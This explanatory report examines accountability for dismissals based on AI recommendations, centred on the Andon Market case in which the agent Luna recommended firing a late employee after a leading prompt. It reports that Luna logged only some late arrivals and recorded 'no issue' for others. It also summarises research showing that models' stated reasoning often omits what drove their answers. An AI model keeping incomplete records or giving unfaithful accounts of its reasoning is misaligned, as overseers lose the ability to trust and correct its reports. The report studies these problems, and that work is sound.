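# Who is accountable when staff are dismissed on an AI recommendation

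## An AI recommends a dismissal: the Andon Market case and the steps of such a decision

Employers now use AI systems to judge their workers. A system may score a worker's output, flag an absence, rank a team or write advice in plain sentences. Output that proposes what to do about a person's job is an AI recommendation, which does not by itself end anyone's employment. A dismissal is any ending of the working relationship at the employer's initiative, including ordinary sackings, redundancies, resignations under pressure and the closing of a courier's account on a delivery app.

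One or more people are usually involved between an AI's recommendation and a dismissal. A reviewer examines the output before anyone acts on it, and a decision-maker, who could have chosen otherwise, makes the choice that ends the job. Often one manager does both. If the dismissal proves unfair or unlawful, somebody has to explain it, and who that should be depends on what each person did and had the power to do. A dismissal at a San Francisco shop in the summer of 2026 is a useful first example because the shop's owner published much of the communication between the AI and the people supervising it.

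### The dismissal at Andon Market

The startup Andon Labs studies how AI agents behave when they run real businesses. An agent here is a language model with tools (email, a payment card, a phone line) that let it carry out tasks over weeks instead of answering one question at a time. The lab's agent, Luna, runs on Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the lab leased a shop at 2102 Union Street for three years and told Luna to run a profitable business there, with internet access, a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, some of them after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April 2026.

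Luna had a fair amount of autonomy. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists supplier orders and changes to staff schedules among the things no human approved beforehand, while broken tools and strategic doubts went to "the Board". The lab still monitored Luna. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a guardrail program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab, whose staff can then intervene over Slack, to any breaches.

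Andon Labs, not Luna, was the legal employer of every worker throughout, and the workers had guaranteed pay and the usual legal protections. When it launched the shop, the company wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added "For now" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

Lab staff asked Luna whether the store had basic rules for its employees. It had none, so Luna immediately wrote a full handbook, including an attendance policy. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within a rolling 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness after a warning could bring reduced hours or termination. Luna later stopped using the handbook. A language model works from the text in its current context, so an agent that has been running for months must search its stored notes to find anything older, and Luna did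 not search them.

One employee, whom the lab has not named, arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when nobody else was working. Luna's replies were mild. When the employee said they would arrive at 10:45, Luna answered that this was no problem and advised against speeding. The employee clocked in at 11:08. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The summary also lists other complaints, including buying personal snacks on the company card and leaving the shop floor without permission.

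Lab staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and check the employee's record against it. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning. According to Mint, it wrote that dismissal was premature "given there's no prior formal step on file". A staff member then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." TIME saw that sentence in the shop's logs, and The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* relayed it. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, conceded to TIME that it was "a leading question" and signalled the outcome he wanted.

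Luna now recommended dismissal. TechFeed reported, though most of the coverage did not, that Luna also proposed an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. The people at the lab chose dismissal. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, and Pirate Wires (2026) pointed out that this meant a human had to give it. Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have intervened against an illegal or unethical decision and saw no need to here, "because the firing was warranted".

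### What the accounts disagree about

Andon Labs disclosed all this on 14 August 2026 in a blog post titled "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire". TIME published its own report the same day and dated the dismissal to the previous month, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*.

Reports disagree on which model Luna was running. The Next Web, drawing on Business Insider's interview with Andon Labs, names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs wrote on X that Luna "was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time", and Mint and TechFeed name the same model. The lab is the more reliable source here. It has also changed Luna's model at least once, since News Anyway reports that Luna was running Claude Fable 5 during a later incident. Such a change may have caused the confusion.

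The reports conflict more seriously over warnings. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, but Mint reports that Luna excused each late arrival and warned nobody. Luna's own message that no formal step was on file fits Mint's version much better. This matters because the handbook allowed dismissal only after a warning. If people at the lab had given warnings in person, those warnings were the ground for the dismissal, and Luna knew of them only because a staff member said so.

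Hardly anyone disputes the sequence of events, but writers differ over which moment in it to call the decision. The lab's announcement on X said that Luna "decided", and its blog post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), referred to "Luna's decision to fire the employee" while admitting that "we had to remind her to act". Perrigo's headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), and OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the incident database of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, both attribute the firing to the AI. The Next Web wrote that Luna "did not decide this on its own", and NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* gives both versions a few lines apart. Whether the lab's review was enough to make the decision a human one is partly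 a question of law.

Nearly all of the evidence comes from the employer. TIME approached the dismissed worker but got no reply, according to *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, Профиль's Russian account of the TIME story. The lab also gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, wrote that the shop had no clear purpose "beyond as a marketing tool" for the startup. Some support for the dismissal itself comes from other staff. A colleague told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable, and Felix Carson, another employee, agreed with Petersson that a human manager would probably have acted sooner.

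### The replay with other models

Andon Labs reran the scenario three times with each of seven leading models, and TechFeed reports the results. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and the lab did not explain why. After a reader on X guessed that the older GPT-4o would have kept the employee on, the lab tested that model too, and it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs.

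Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommended dismissal half the time would still recommend it in all three runs one time in eight, and in none of them just as often. The lab's claim on X that "most models would have done the same" rests on four models and twelve runs. The replay also varied the model but kept the scenario fixed, so it cannot show how the models would have answered a neutral question.

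A comparison with the live shop is more informative. In July, after the dismissal, a worker told Luna they would be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna logged "no issue". TechFeed counts 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings across Andon Market and a café in Stockholm that the lab runs with another agent. Models that readily recommend dismissal when a person asks take no action on the same conduct when nobody does. In this case, the people who asked therefore strongly influenced the result before any of them reviewed it.

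### The steps of a dismissal

The case has eight steps, which recur in most dismissals that involve an AI recommendation. A firm needs a list of these steps before it can record who does what, for example in a RACI matrix (a table that shows who carries out, owns, advises on and is told about each task).

| Step | Who may stand at it | At Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy | Senior managers, human resources, lawyers; a software supplier whose product comes with default rules or thresholds | Luna wrote the handbook after lab staff asked about rules |
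| Collecting data | Line managers, payroll and IT staff, customers who rate workers; the supplier of the monitoring software | Clock-in times, messages and a shop camera; Luna logged six of 17 late arrivals |
| Framing the question to the AI | The manager who writes the prompt; the supplier that fixed what a score measures | A staff member asked about "the right fit" |
| Recommending | The AI system, which a supplier built and the employer set up | Luna: a verbal warning, later dismissal or a final warning |
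| Reviewing | Human resources, a line manager, a lawyer, a panel | Lab staff |
| Deciding | Whoever has the power to end the contract | Lab staff or Luna, depending on who tells the story |
| Telling the worker | A line manager or human resources; sometimes an automatic message | A person, in conversation |
| Hearing an appeal | A more senior manager, a panel, a platform's support team, an outside body | None reported |

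The steps do not always come in this order. At Andon Market, the lab framed the question twice and supplied new facts in between. Claw Times, relaying NBC News, reports that Luna also turned camera data into policy, writing stricter phone rules into the handbook after footage showed an employee using a phone during a slow hour. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Petersson said.

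Framing is the easiest step to overlook because it may consist of one typed sentence. Luna first proposed a warning, then proposed dismissal after the staff member reported earlier formal conversations and hinted at the answer. Under the handbook, the report alone could justify the change because it supplied the missing warning. The hint could also have caused the change, and no one can tell from the logs which did, because Luna received both before answering again. The lab's hiring tests show that what people tell the model does matter. The lab also replayed Luna's choice of a replacement, and the models recommended hiring a doubtful applicant in all 21 runs. After the lab reminded them of the dismissed employee's conduct, they advised checking references first in 18 of the 21.

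Reviewing a dismissal and deciding on it are different steps, even when one person does both with a single click, because a reviewer may have no power to refuse. The Conversation recounts an older case in which a chain of automated systems dismissed a worker called Diallo, and his managers could neither explain the dismissal nor overrule it. None of the people involved had decided to dismiss him. The process began because a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. The reviewers at Andon Market could refuse, but the reports identify them only as lab staff, so the person who asked the leading question may also have reviewed the answer.

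The software supplier can influence several of the early steps without ever meeting the worker. It may choose the default thresholds, decide what a "performance score" counts, and train the model that writes the advice. The choice of model can affect the outcome, since in the replay the same record led to dismissal with some models but not with another. At Andon Market, Anthropic supplied the model, while Andon Labs built the agent and employed the staff. Most employers buy the whole product from a vendor. US courts have begun to hear claims against such vendors, at least over hiring. *From Hire to Fire* summarises Mobley v. Workday, in which a man over forty sued a human-resources software company after more than a hundred rejections through its systems. The court let his discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, but that ruling did not decide whether the claim was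 valid or settle any question about dismissals.

### Discipline, redundancy and closed accounts

The Andon Market case is one of individual discipline. The employer says that a particular person did something wrong or worked too poorly, and the AI recommendation is about that person's record. A reviewer can check it by reading one file and asking the worker for an explanation. This is harder when many workers are involved. Tangermann's *Amazon Used An AI to Automatically Fire Low-Productivity Workers* describes, from documents obtained by The Verge, a computer system that tracked warehouse workers against productivity quotas and dismissed hundreds who missed them, although the computer did not make every decision. A quota system can produce the same kind of recommendation for a whole warehouse without the long exchange of messages about one employee that Luna's case took.

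In a redundancy, the firm is cutting posts and has to choose who goes from among people who may all have done their jobs properly. The AI output is typically a ranking or a set of scores, and each person's place depends on everyone else's. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole pool and the criteria, because if the system has overrated a colleague, the error does not appear in the record of the person who loses the job. Most of the choice happens at the policy step, when someone decides whether length of service, sales figures or a manager's ratings will count, and how much.

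In platform work, a single automatic event can serve as recommendation, decision and notice, for example when a ride-hailing or delivery company closes an account after a fraud flag or a fall in customer ratings. The appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. Many platforms also treat their workers as self-employed, so ordinary dismissal law may not cover them even though they lose their income. Профиль's account of the TIME story notes that automated dismissals had happened before Andon Market, especially among temporary workers under algorithmic control. If the lab's claim to a first is correct, it is correct only for a language model in the role of manager.

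### How common the practice is

The best figures cover algorithmic management in general, meaning software that takes over all or part of tasks that managers used to do, and not dismissal specifically. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), published by the OECD, reports a survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of firms in the United States used at least one such tool, against an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. Firms that only used a program to assign shifts were included in these figures. The survey therefore shows that most firms in the five Western countries have the data and the tools, but it did not measure how often firms use them to dismiss staff. Unclear accountability was among the concerns that managers raised most often.

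A poll that a company runs for publicity may show that some managers use AI to decide on layoffs, but it is weak evidence of how many do. Pollsters usually recruit for such polls from online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small payments, and take their word for it that they are managers. The margin of error, about three percentage points for a sample of 1,000, covers only chance variation in a random sample, not differences between panel members and other managers. People who fill in online surveys for money may well use chatbots more than most. Loose wording can also inflate the count, because a manager who had a chatbot polish a redundancy letter could truthfully report using AI in a layoff decision. Pollsters can seldom check the answers against company records, and the company that pays for the poll benefits when a high number makes the news.

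Surveys of firms can also miss some uses of AI in dismissals. Fortune (2025) found that far fewer companies were writing coherent training and guidelines on language models than were talking about how staff should use them. A manager who pastes a subordinate's record into a chatbot and asks what to do has taken the framing step alone, and the employer may not know that the chatbot made a recommendation.

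## Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability

Asking who was responsible for a dismissal can mean asking who did the work behind it, who could have stopped it, who has to explain it or who has to pay. At Andon Market, Luna kept the attendance record and wrote the advice, lab staff could overrule it, Petersson explained the outcome to reporters, and Andon Labs, as the legal employer, would have owed any compensation.

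Whoever has to carry out a task is responsible for it. A payroll assistant who has to compile an attendance file is responsible for doing so, even if she has no say over what happens to the worker. People also use "responsibility" when they judge someone for what she did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these two uses prospective and retrospective responsibility. If the assistant leaves a doctor's note out of the file, others can blame her for the omission. Using "responsibility" for the task and "blame" for the later judgement avoids confusion.

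Authority is the recognised power to make, change or refuse a decision. A regional director may have the power to stop any dismissal in her shops even if she never opens a file.

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct, and another can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Answerability is one part of accountability, the duty to give reasons and answer questions. A shop manager may have to defend a dismissal at a hearing even though head office ordered it and he had no power to prevent it.

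Liability is the legal duty to bear the consequences, usually by paying. It can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. For example, a company that buys a shop along with its debts may have to compensate a worker the previous owner dismissed.

### What makes someone accountable

Accountability is the hardest of these terms to define, partly because people use it as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch public-administration scholar Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality admired in an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement for calling an actor to account. Whether a company that claims the virtue also has the mechanism is a question of fact. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) lists what to look for.

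Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition of accountability is not limited to governments. It requires an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a forum, the person or body to which the actor reports, such as a superior, a court or even a journalist. The actor has a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish but can still obtain redress, and because a forum may also reward good conduct.

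In a firm that uses AI recommendations, the parts of his definition might apply to a line manager, an HR director and a board as follows.

| Part of the definition | Line manager | HR director | Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | The HR director | The board | Shareholders, or a court if the worker sues |
| What the actor must justify | Dismissing this worker on this record | The procedure and the choice of AI tool | Letting AI recommend dismissals at all |
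| What the forum may ask | What did you check besides the recommendation? | How often do reviewers refuse one? | What did you know about the tool's errors? |
| Possible judgement | The decision was sound, or hasty | The procedure was adequate, or not | The policy was acceptable, or unlawful |
| Possible consequences | A reprimand; loss of the power to dismiss | A lower bonus; loss of the post | Removal of directors; an order against the company |

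The HR director is an actor when she answers to the board and a forum when the line manager answers to her. Unless the dismissed worker sues, nobody in the table has to answer to anyone acting for the worker. Accountability can therefore work at every level of a firm without the worker ever learning why she lost her job. The worker gains a forum of her own only if someone can question the people involved on her behalf and reverse the decision.

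By this standard, Andon Labs was transparent but not accountable when it published its exchanges with Luna. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, not a form of it, because no particular forum has to examine what is published. TIME's questions to Petersson came closer to accountability, and he risked bad publicity when he conceded the leading question. But TIME could not reinstate the worker, and no report describes an appeal.

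Accountability also differs from control. It concerns what an actor has already done, whereas control includes orders and incentives that direct the actor beforehand. If a firm responds to a bad dismissal by requiring HR to approve future ones, it gains more control over line managers, but the approval step does not by itself oblige anyone to justify a decision later.

An outside forum must also decide whom to question, and Bovens describes four ways to do so. It can turn to the organisation itself, as courts often do, which avoids working out which official did what. It can let the person at the top answer for everyone and leave superiors to deal with their subordinates internally. It can pick any member and make her answer for the whole, though Bovens thinks this suits only special cases such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by her own contribution. He considers this by far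 the fairest, but it needs the most evidence. After an AI recommendation, that evidence includes who wrote the prompt and who read the answer.

### Who is a fit person to blame

A manager may have a forum above her and still be the wrong person to blame. Moral philosophers disagree about what makes someone the right person to blame. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues for three distinct kinds of moral responsibility. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses her character, so that others may admire or despise her for it. She is answerable for the act if others can assess the reasons she took to justify it. She is accountable if others may sanction her, if only by getting angry, for breaking the basic demands of a relationship.

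Talbert (2016), reviewing Shoemaker's later book *Responsibility from the Margins*, describes cases in which a person is responsible in one sense but not another. A psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, but he cannot properly see other people's interests as reasons, so he is neither answerable nor accountable for it. Someone with a mild intellectual disability may be a poor target for criticism of her judgement, yet others can fairly demand that she feel what she has done. A person may act on a whim that reveals nothing about her character but still shows a lack of regard for someone else. A normally careful manager who once approves a dismissal without opening the file could be an example. The worker has grounds for anger even though the lapse was out of character.

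Talbert explains that others can ask an answerable person why she did something instead of not doing it. At Andon Market, whoever chose dismissal should be able to explain why the final written warning that Luna also proposed was not enough. The employee's frequent lateness doesn't explain this, because it supports the warning too.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker treats a husband who gives his wife her least favourite flowers every anniversary as answerable, and one who has several affairs as accountable. Smith replies that both are answerable for what their conduct reveals about their judgement, and that the affairs are simply a worse failing. The disagreement matters little for dismissals, since both philosophers tie answerability to a person's own assessment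 of reasons. Smith adds that someone can be answerable in principle even when nobody is in a position to demand an answer. A manager can therefore owe a worker reasons even if the firm has no forum that could make her give them.

### When authority and responsibility do not match

Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer, published his principles of management in 1916. According to *General and Industrial Management*, Reshef's university notes on Fayol's book, Fayol held that responsibility is "a corollary of authority" and arises wherever someone exercises authority. *General Principles of Management (Henri Fayol)* reproduces wording in which he links responsibility to sanction, the reward or penalty that goes with the use of power. His "responsibility" is therefore close to what Bovens means by accountability, and has little to do with who carries out a task.

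Under Fayol's rule, anyone who holds power must also bear the consequences of using it. Teachers of management sometimes add the converse, that anyone who is held responsible must also have authority. Sharma's lecture notes, for example, call for "parity of authority and responsibility".

Suppose a firm's software proposes dismissals and a line manager must sign each one, with no power to refuse. On Fayol's wording, she exercises no authority by signing, so no responsibility arises from it. On the parity version, she has responsibility without matching authority, and the firm should either let her refuse or stop treating the dismissals as hers. Both versions point to whoever required managers to sign and decided what the software counts. That person did exercise authority, perhaps a year earlier and over hundreds of workers at once.

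The manager still has some duties. If she notices that the file belongs to a different employee and keeps quiet, others can blame her. But she cannot explain why the firm dismissed this worker instead of warning him, because she never made that choice.

In practice, a manager may have the formal right to reject an AI recommendation but know that doing so will count against her. Fayol distinguished official authority, which comes with a post, from personal authority, which comes from qualities such as experience and intelligence. A junior reviewer may have the official authority to reject a recommendation but too little personal authority to do it.

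Another of Fayol's principles, that an employee should take orders from only one superior, applies to Andon Market. HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management* reports that he regarded dual command as one of management's greatest sins. The employee who came in late had two superiors. If people at the lab gave formal warnings while Luna excused the lateness, the employee had good reason to wonder which of them had authority.

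### Four people and one dismissal

Responsibility, authority, accountability and liability can fall to different people, as in this invented case. Dara owns four bakeries as a sole trader, so she is the employer. Her software recommends dismissing a baker for repeated lateness. Ana, a payroll assistant, has responsibility for the task of preparing the file. Ben, the area manager, has the authority to refuse the recommendation but accepts it. Carla, the head of HR, is accountable to an appeal panel. She must justify the dismissal to the panel, which can question her, reverse the result and cut her bonus. The panel upholds the dismissal, but a court later finds it unlawful, and Dara is liable and pays compensation.

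If Dara takes away Ben's right to refuse, his signature becomes a formality and the authority passes to her, because she made the rule that the software's recommendations stand. Ana still prepares the file, Carla still faces the panel and Dara still pays.

If a program compiles the file instead of Ana, only the work moves to the program. Dara should then assign someone to check the file, because Ana, who used to see every clock-in time, no longer looks at them.

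Abolishing the panel, by contrast, removes Carla's accountability without passing it to anyone else. She may still publish a written statement of reasons, but no one inside the business can question her about it or act on what she writes. The baker can still sue, and Dara, as the employer, would have to answer in court.

If Dara had turned the business into a limited company before the dismissal, the company would be the employer and owe the compensation. Dara would usually not have to pay it herself, although she would have as much power over the bakeries as before.

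Some changes to the case affect who is to blame, but Dara still has to pay. If Ben approves the dismissal without reading the file, he has failed to use his authority properly and cannot explain why he chose dismissal over a warning. If Ana hid a doctor's note, much of the blame shifts to her, because Ben decided on the evidence he had.

### Can the AI itself be accountable?

People who doubt that an AI can be held accountable often quote a typed page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. According to the page, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

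*A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 tweet by the user @bumblebike, which *Denial of Judgment and Responsibility* (2023) dates to 17 February. Jonty Wareing, replying to Willison's request for information, said that someone had found the page among their father's work documents. @bumblebike wrote that a 2019 flood destroyed it. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding the page, but this proves little because branch offices apparently produced material that never reached the archive. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source, so it does not independently confirm the origin.

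Readers online have also deciphered text showing through the paper. It describes a "computer mandate" in which the computer's responsibility is to perform as the programmer directed and its accountability is "none whatsoever". This makes a hoax less likely, and the page is probably genuine, but the main evidence for its date and its link to IBM is one social media user's claim.

The slide's conclusion does not follow from its premise alone. If a computer cannot be accountable, a firm might still let it decide, provided that somebody else answers for the result. A fuller argument goes like this:

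1. An accountable party must be able to give its own reasons for what it did, and consequences must be able to affect it.
2. Present AI systems do not meet these conditions.
3. Someone must answer for every dismissal.
4. Therefore a person or an organisation must answer when an AI system recommends or makes one.

The third premise is a moral claim that most people would grant, but the argument does not identify the person. Porter offers one way to do so in a thesis on harm from autonomous systems. She traces attributability back to the people who delegated the task, even when they did not foresee the harm.

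Critics can attack the first premise by asking what purpose consequences serve. Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable* that people can monitor computers more closely than they can monitor employees, and can correct computers far more invasively. He concedes that a computer cannot suffer social punishment, but says such punishment is only a means to a goal. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), Daniel Tigard also looks for a workable sense in which people can hold machines responsible.

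Masley has a point if the goal is better future conduct, and Bovens himself lists learning among the purposes of accountability. But Bovens also lists preventing abuses of power, and correcting a program does little to restrain the people who deploy it. Correction is not automatic either. Luna continued to excuse lateness after the dismissal.

It is also unclear what would bear the consequences. If the lab replaced Luna's model as a penalty, the new model would take over Luna's name and notes, and no one has shown that the old model would lose anything it values.

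### Companies as a precedent

The best reason to doubt that only humans can be accountable is that people already hold companies responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit defended this practice in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, even though it has no mind apart from those of its members.

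A company's decisions can also differ from what most of its members want. Suppose three directors will dismiss a worker only if he broke a rule and the breach was serious. The first director believes both. The second believes he broke the rule but thinks the breach was minor, and the third thinks such a breach would be serious but doubts he committed it. Each claim has a majority of two to one. If the board votes on the claims separately, it must dismiss him, although two of the three directors think he should stay. Those two could fairly say they did not favour the result. On List and Pettit's view, both the company and its members should answer for it.

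In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List extended the argument. He tentatively argued that AI systems could, under certain conditions, be responsible moral agents, as companies are. He also proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if designers built them to function as moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to someone else.

The comparison with companies shows that an accountable party need not be human, but it does not show that Luna can be one. A company has assets that a court can seize and officers who can attend a hearing and may lose money or their jobs when the company does wrong. Luna's budget belonged to Andon Labs, which was already liable.

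### What a model's stated reasons are worth

Luna can give reasons for a recommendation whenever somebody asks. It can cite the handbook and count the late arrivals, and a reviewer can check both against the records. If the reasons are correct, they may justify a dismissal, but they may not explain why Luna recommended it, because a model can write a sound argument for a conclusion it reached for some other reason. Researchers call a stated explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

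Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. The staff member's question about "the right fit" is much like these hints. If it caused Luna to recommend dismissal, a list of late arrivals would not reveal it.

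Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tested models without hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked whether one thing was greater than another, then reversed the question. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. In the revised version of the paper, the rate of such contradictions was 13% for the small model GPT-4o-mini and well under 1% for the best reasoning models. The problem varies greatly with the model and the test, and both studies used models older than the one Luna ran, so their percentages do not carry over to it. A firm could test its own system by repeating the request as a neutral question and checking whether the recommendation changes.

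People also misreport their reasons. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's argument that people often form moral attitudes first and justify them afterwards. A manager's account of how she reached a decision may be no more accurate than Luna's. But the manager can stand by her reasons at a hearing, respond when someone shows that they are wrong, and lose her job if she lied.

A reviewer can also adopt the reasons in a model's recommendation as her own. She does this by checking the lateness figures, considering a warning instead of dismissal, and being able to explain why she rejected it. Why the model produced those reasons then matters much less. If she only forwards the model's text, nobody at the hearing can explain why the firm chose dismissal.

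## The RACI matrix applied to a dismissal

A firm can decide before any dismissal who will have to give the reasons for it, and many firms record such arrangements in a RACI matrix. The matrix lists tasks down the side and roles along the top, with letters in the cells for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed. Toolpack's *Role and responsibility charting and mapping*, a guide for practitioners, recommends drawing one because people who are unsure what their colleagues are supposed to do miss some tasks and do others twice. At one college, for example, three people designed the class schedule in the same week. In a dismissal, a missed task is the greater danger, because each manager can assume that another has checked the AI's figures.

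### From responsibility charts to four letters

Charts of this kind are older than the name RACI, and it is unclear who first used those letters. In the 1950s American companies began using the linear responsibility chart, a grid of tasks and posts with a symbol in each cell showing the post's role in the task. A 1954 article in Dun's Review and Modern Industry presented it as a new tool for executives. The technique later spread to public services. Gilmore and Nelson, in *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, introduce it through a yearly programme at the Wharton School, where forty senior prison officials from across the United States learned management methods to take back to their organisations.

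In the most common version today, the Responsible person does the work, and several people can share that role. The Accountable person signs off the work and answers for its success or failure. Consulted people give their opinions in a two-way exchange, while Informed people only hear about the work, often after it is done. In a factory's maintenance department, for example, a technician might be Responsible for entering data about a broken machine and a supervisor Accountable for the data's accuracy. An engineer who knows the machine is Consulted, and the planner who schedules repairs is Informed.

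Most manuals allow only one Accountable person per task. If two managers must sign off a dismissal, each can skim the file believing the other has read it, and each can send the worker to the other when she asks for reasons. Naming one person also settles who decides if the managers disagree. A firm can still have one Accountable person for the attendance data and another for the decision, since these are separate tasks. When two people seem to be Accountable for the same row, the row usually contains two tasks and the firm should split it. Committees fit the rule badly. If three directors vote on a dismissal, the chair can be Accountable for holding a fair meeting, but everyone who voted for the result is accountable for it.

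Manuals define R and A differently. In *Organizational Transitions* (1977), the management scholars Richard Beckhard and Reuben Harris gave the R to the person who has to start an action and see it through, and used A for approval, the right to veto it. The R therefore carries ownership in their scheme, while the A does in most RACI guides. If HR prepares a dismissal and a regional director signs it, HR owns the dismissal under Beckhard and Harris's definitions, but the director owns it under the usual ones. A firm whose HR staff and directors learned from different manuals may discover, once the worker sues, that each group thought the other owned the dismissal. The firm should write its definitions at the top of the table.

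Accountable also means less in RACI than in Bovens's definition, because the matrix has a cell for the actor but none for the forum, the person or body that questions the actor. A firm can add the forum by writing its name next to each A.

### Recommending and deciding

RACI has no letter for recommending or deciding, which makes it awkward to use when an AI system recommends a dismissal. RAPID, a scheme from the consultancy Bain, has letters for both. Bain's summary of its Harvard Business Review article lists five roles: recommending a course of action, agreeing to it before it can go ahead, giving input on whether it is feasible, deciding, and performing it. The decider commits the organisation. DACI, another alternative, has a Driver, an Approver, Contributors and people who are Informed. The Driver gathers information and usually puts a proposal to the Approver, who decides.

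*The limits of RACI* (2022), by the consultancy McKinsey, goes further and tells firms not to use the matrix for decisions at all. It advises them to let more people contribute to a decision but fewer people vote on it. McKinsey's own scheme, DARE, separates deciders, advisers, recommenders and the people who execute. Bain and McKinsey both sell advice on how to organise decisions, so their preference for their own schemes is weak evidence that RACI fails. But their shared complaint does apply to dismissals, because a manager who sees an R beside her name cannot tell from the letter whether she is to propose a dismissal or decide on it.

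Accounts of the dismissal at Andon Market also differ on who held which RAPID role. Several cast Luna as the recommender and the lab as the decider. But in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna recommends a warning before "agreeing to dismissal" after more prompting from the human manager. By that wording, the manager recommended dismissal and Luna agreed. The logs are consistent with either reading, because the manager hinted at dismissal without proposing it.

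A firm can keep RACI and still separate the two roles by giving recommending and deciding their own rows, each with its own A.

### Andon Market as a matrix

In this reconstruction of the Andon Market dismissal, a plain letter marks a role that the published accounts support, and a letter with a question mark marks an inference. A question mark alone means the accounts don't settle which role, if any, applies, and a dash means they report no role.

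| Step | Luna | Lab staff who questioned Luna | Lab management | The employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the policy | R | C? | A? | I? |
| Collecting data | R | R | A? | – |
| Framing the question to the AI | – | R | A? | – |
| Recommending | R | C | A? | – |
| Reviewing | – | R? | A? | ? |
| Deciding | R? | R? | A? | – |
| Telling the worker | C | R? | A? | I |
| Hearing an appeal | ? | ? | ? | ? |

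The A (accountable) is uncertain in every row. Andon Labs was the employer, but naming the company does not identify the person who has to explain the decision. Petersson's defense of the dismissal to reporters does not show that he approved it. Luna reported to "the Board", but no account lists its members, so even the heading "Lab management" is a guess.

The row for the dismissal decision is the least clear. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, writes that humans "reviewed and carried out the decision", which suggests that somebody or something had decided before the review began. The Next Web reports that they reviewed and carried out a recommendation. Neither wording identifies a person who chose dismissal over the final written warning.

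An entry in Luna's log concerns a shift when, according to Mint, the employee messaged that they were heading out and the camera showed the shop open and empty. Luna reported the incident to the Board and wrote that it "reinforces the separation already greenlit". Someone had apparently approved the dismissal by then, and Luna expected the Board to know about it. The entry does not identify who approved it, but it shows that the employee was still working alone in the shop afterwards and that Luna kept adding evidence to the file. Evidence from after the approval cannot have been a reason for it, so anyone reviewing the file needs the date of each entry.

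No published document fills the gap. *On Running a Real Business* describes decisions that Luna made alone and problems it took to the Board, but does not mention dismissal among either. In June 2026, before the dismissal, Fortune reported that Petersson described the lab's AI-run operations as having zero human "decision-makers". Applied to dismissals, this would leave the deciding row with no A, but it does not fit this case because people at the lab prompted the review of the employee and could have refused the result.

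Lab staff share the R for collecting data because they reported the formal conversations that had taken place offline. The I for the policy has a question mark because nobody has reported that the employee received the handbook. TechFeed dates the handbook to six days before the hiring, so there was time to hand it over. The employee's cell in the reviewing row is open because no account mentions a chance to respond before the lab decided.

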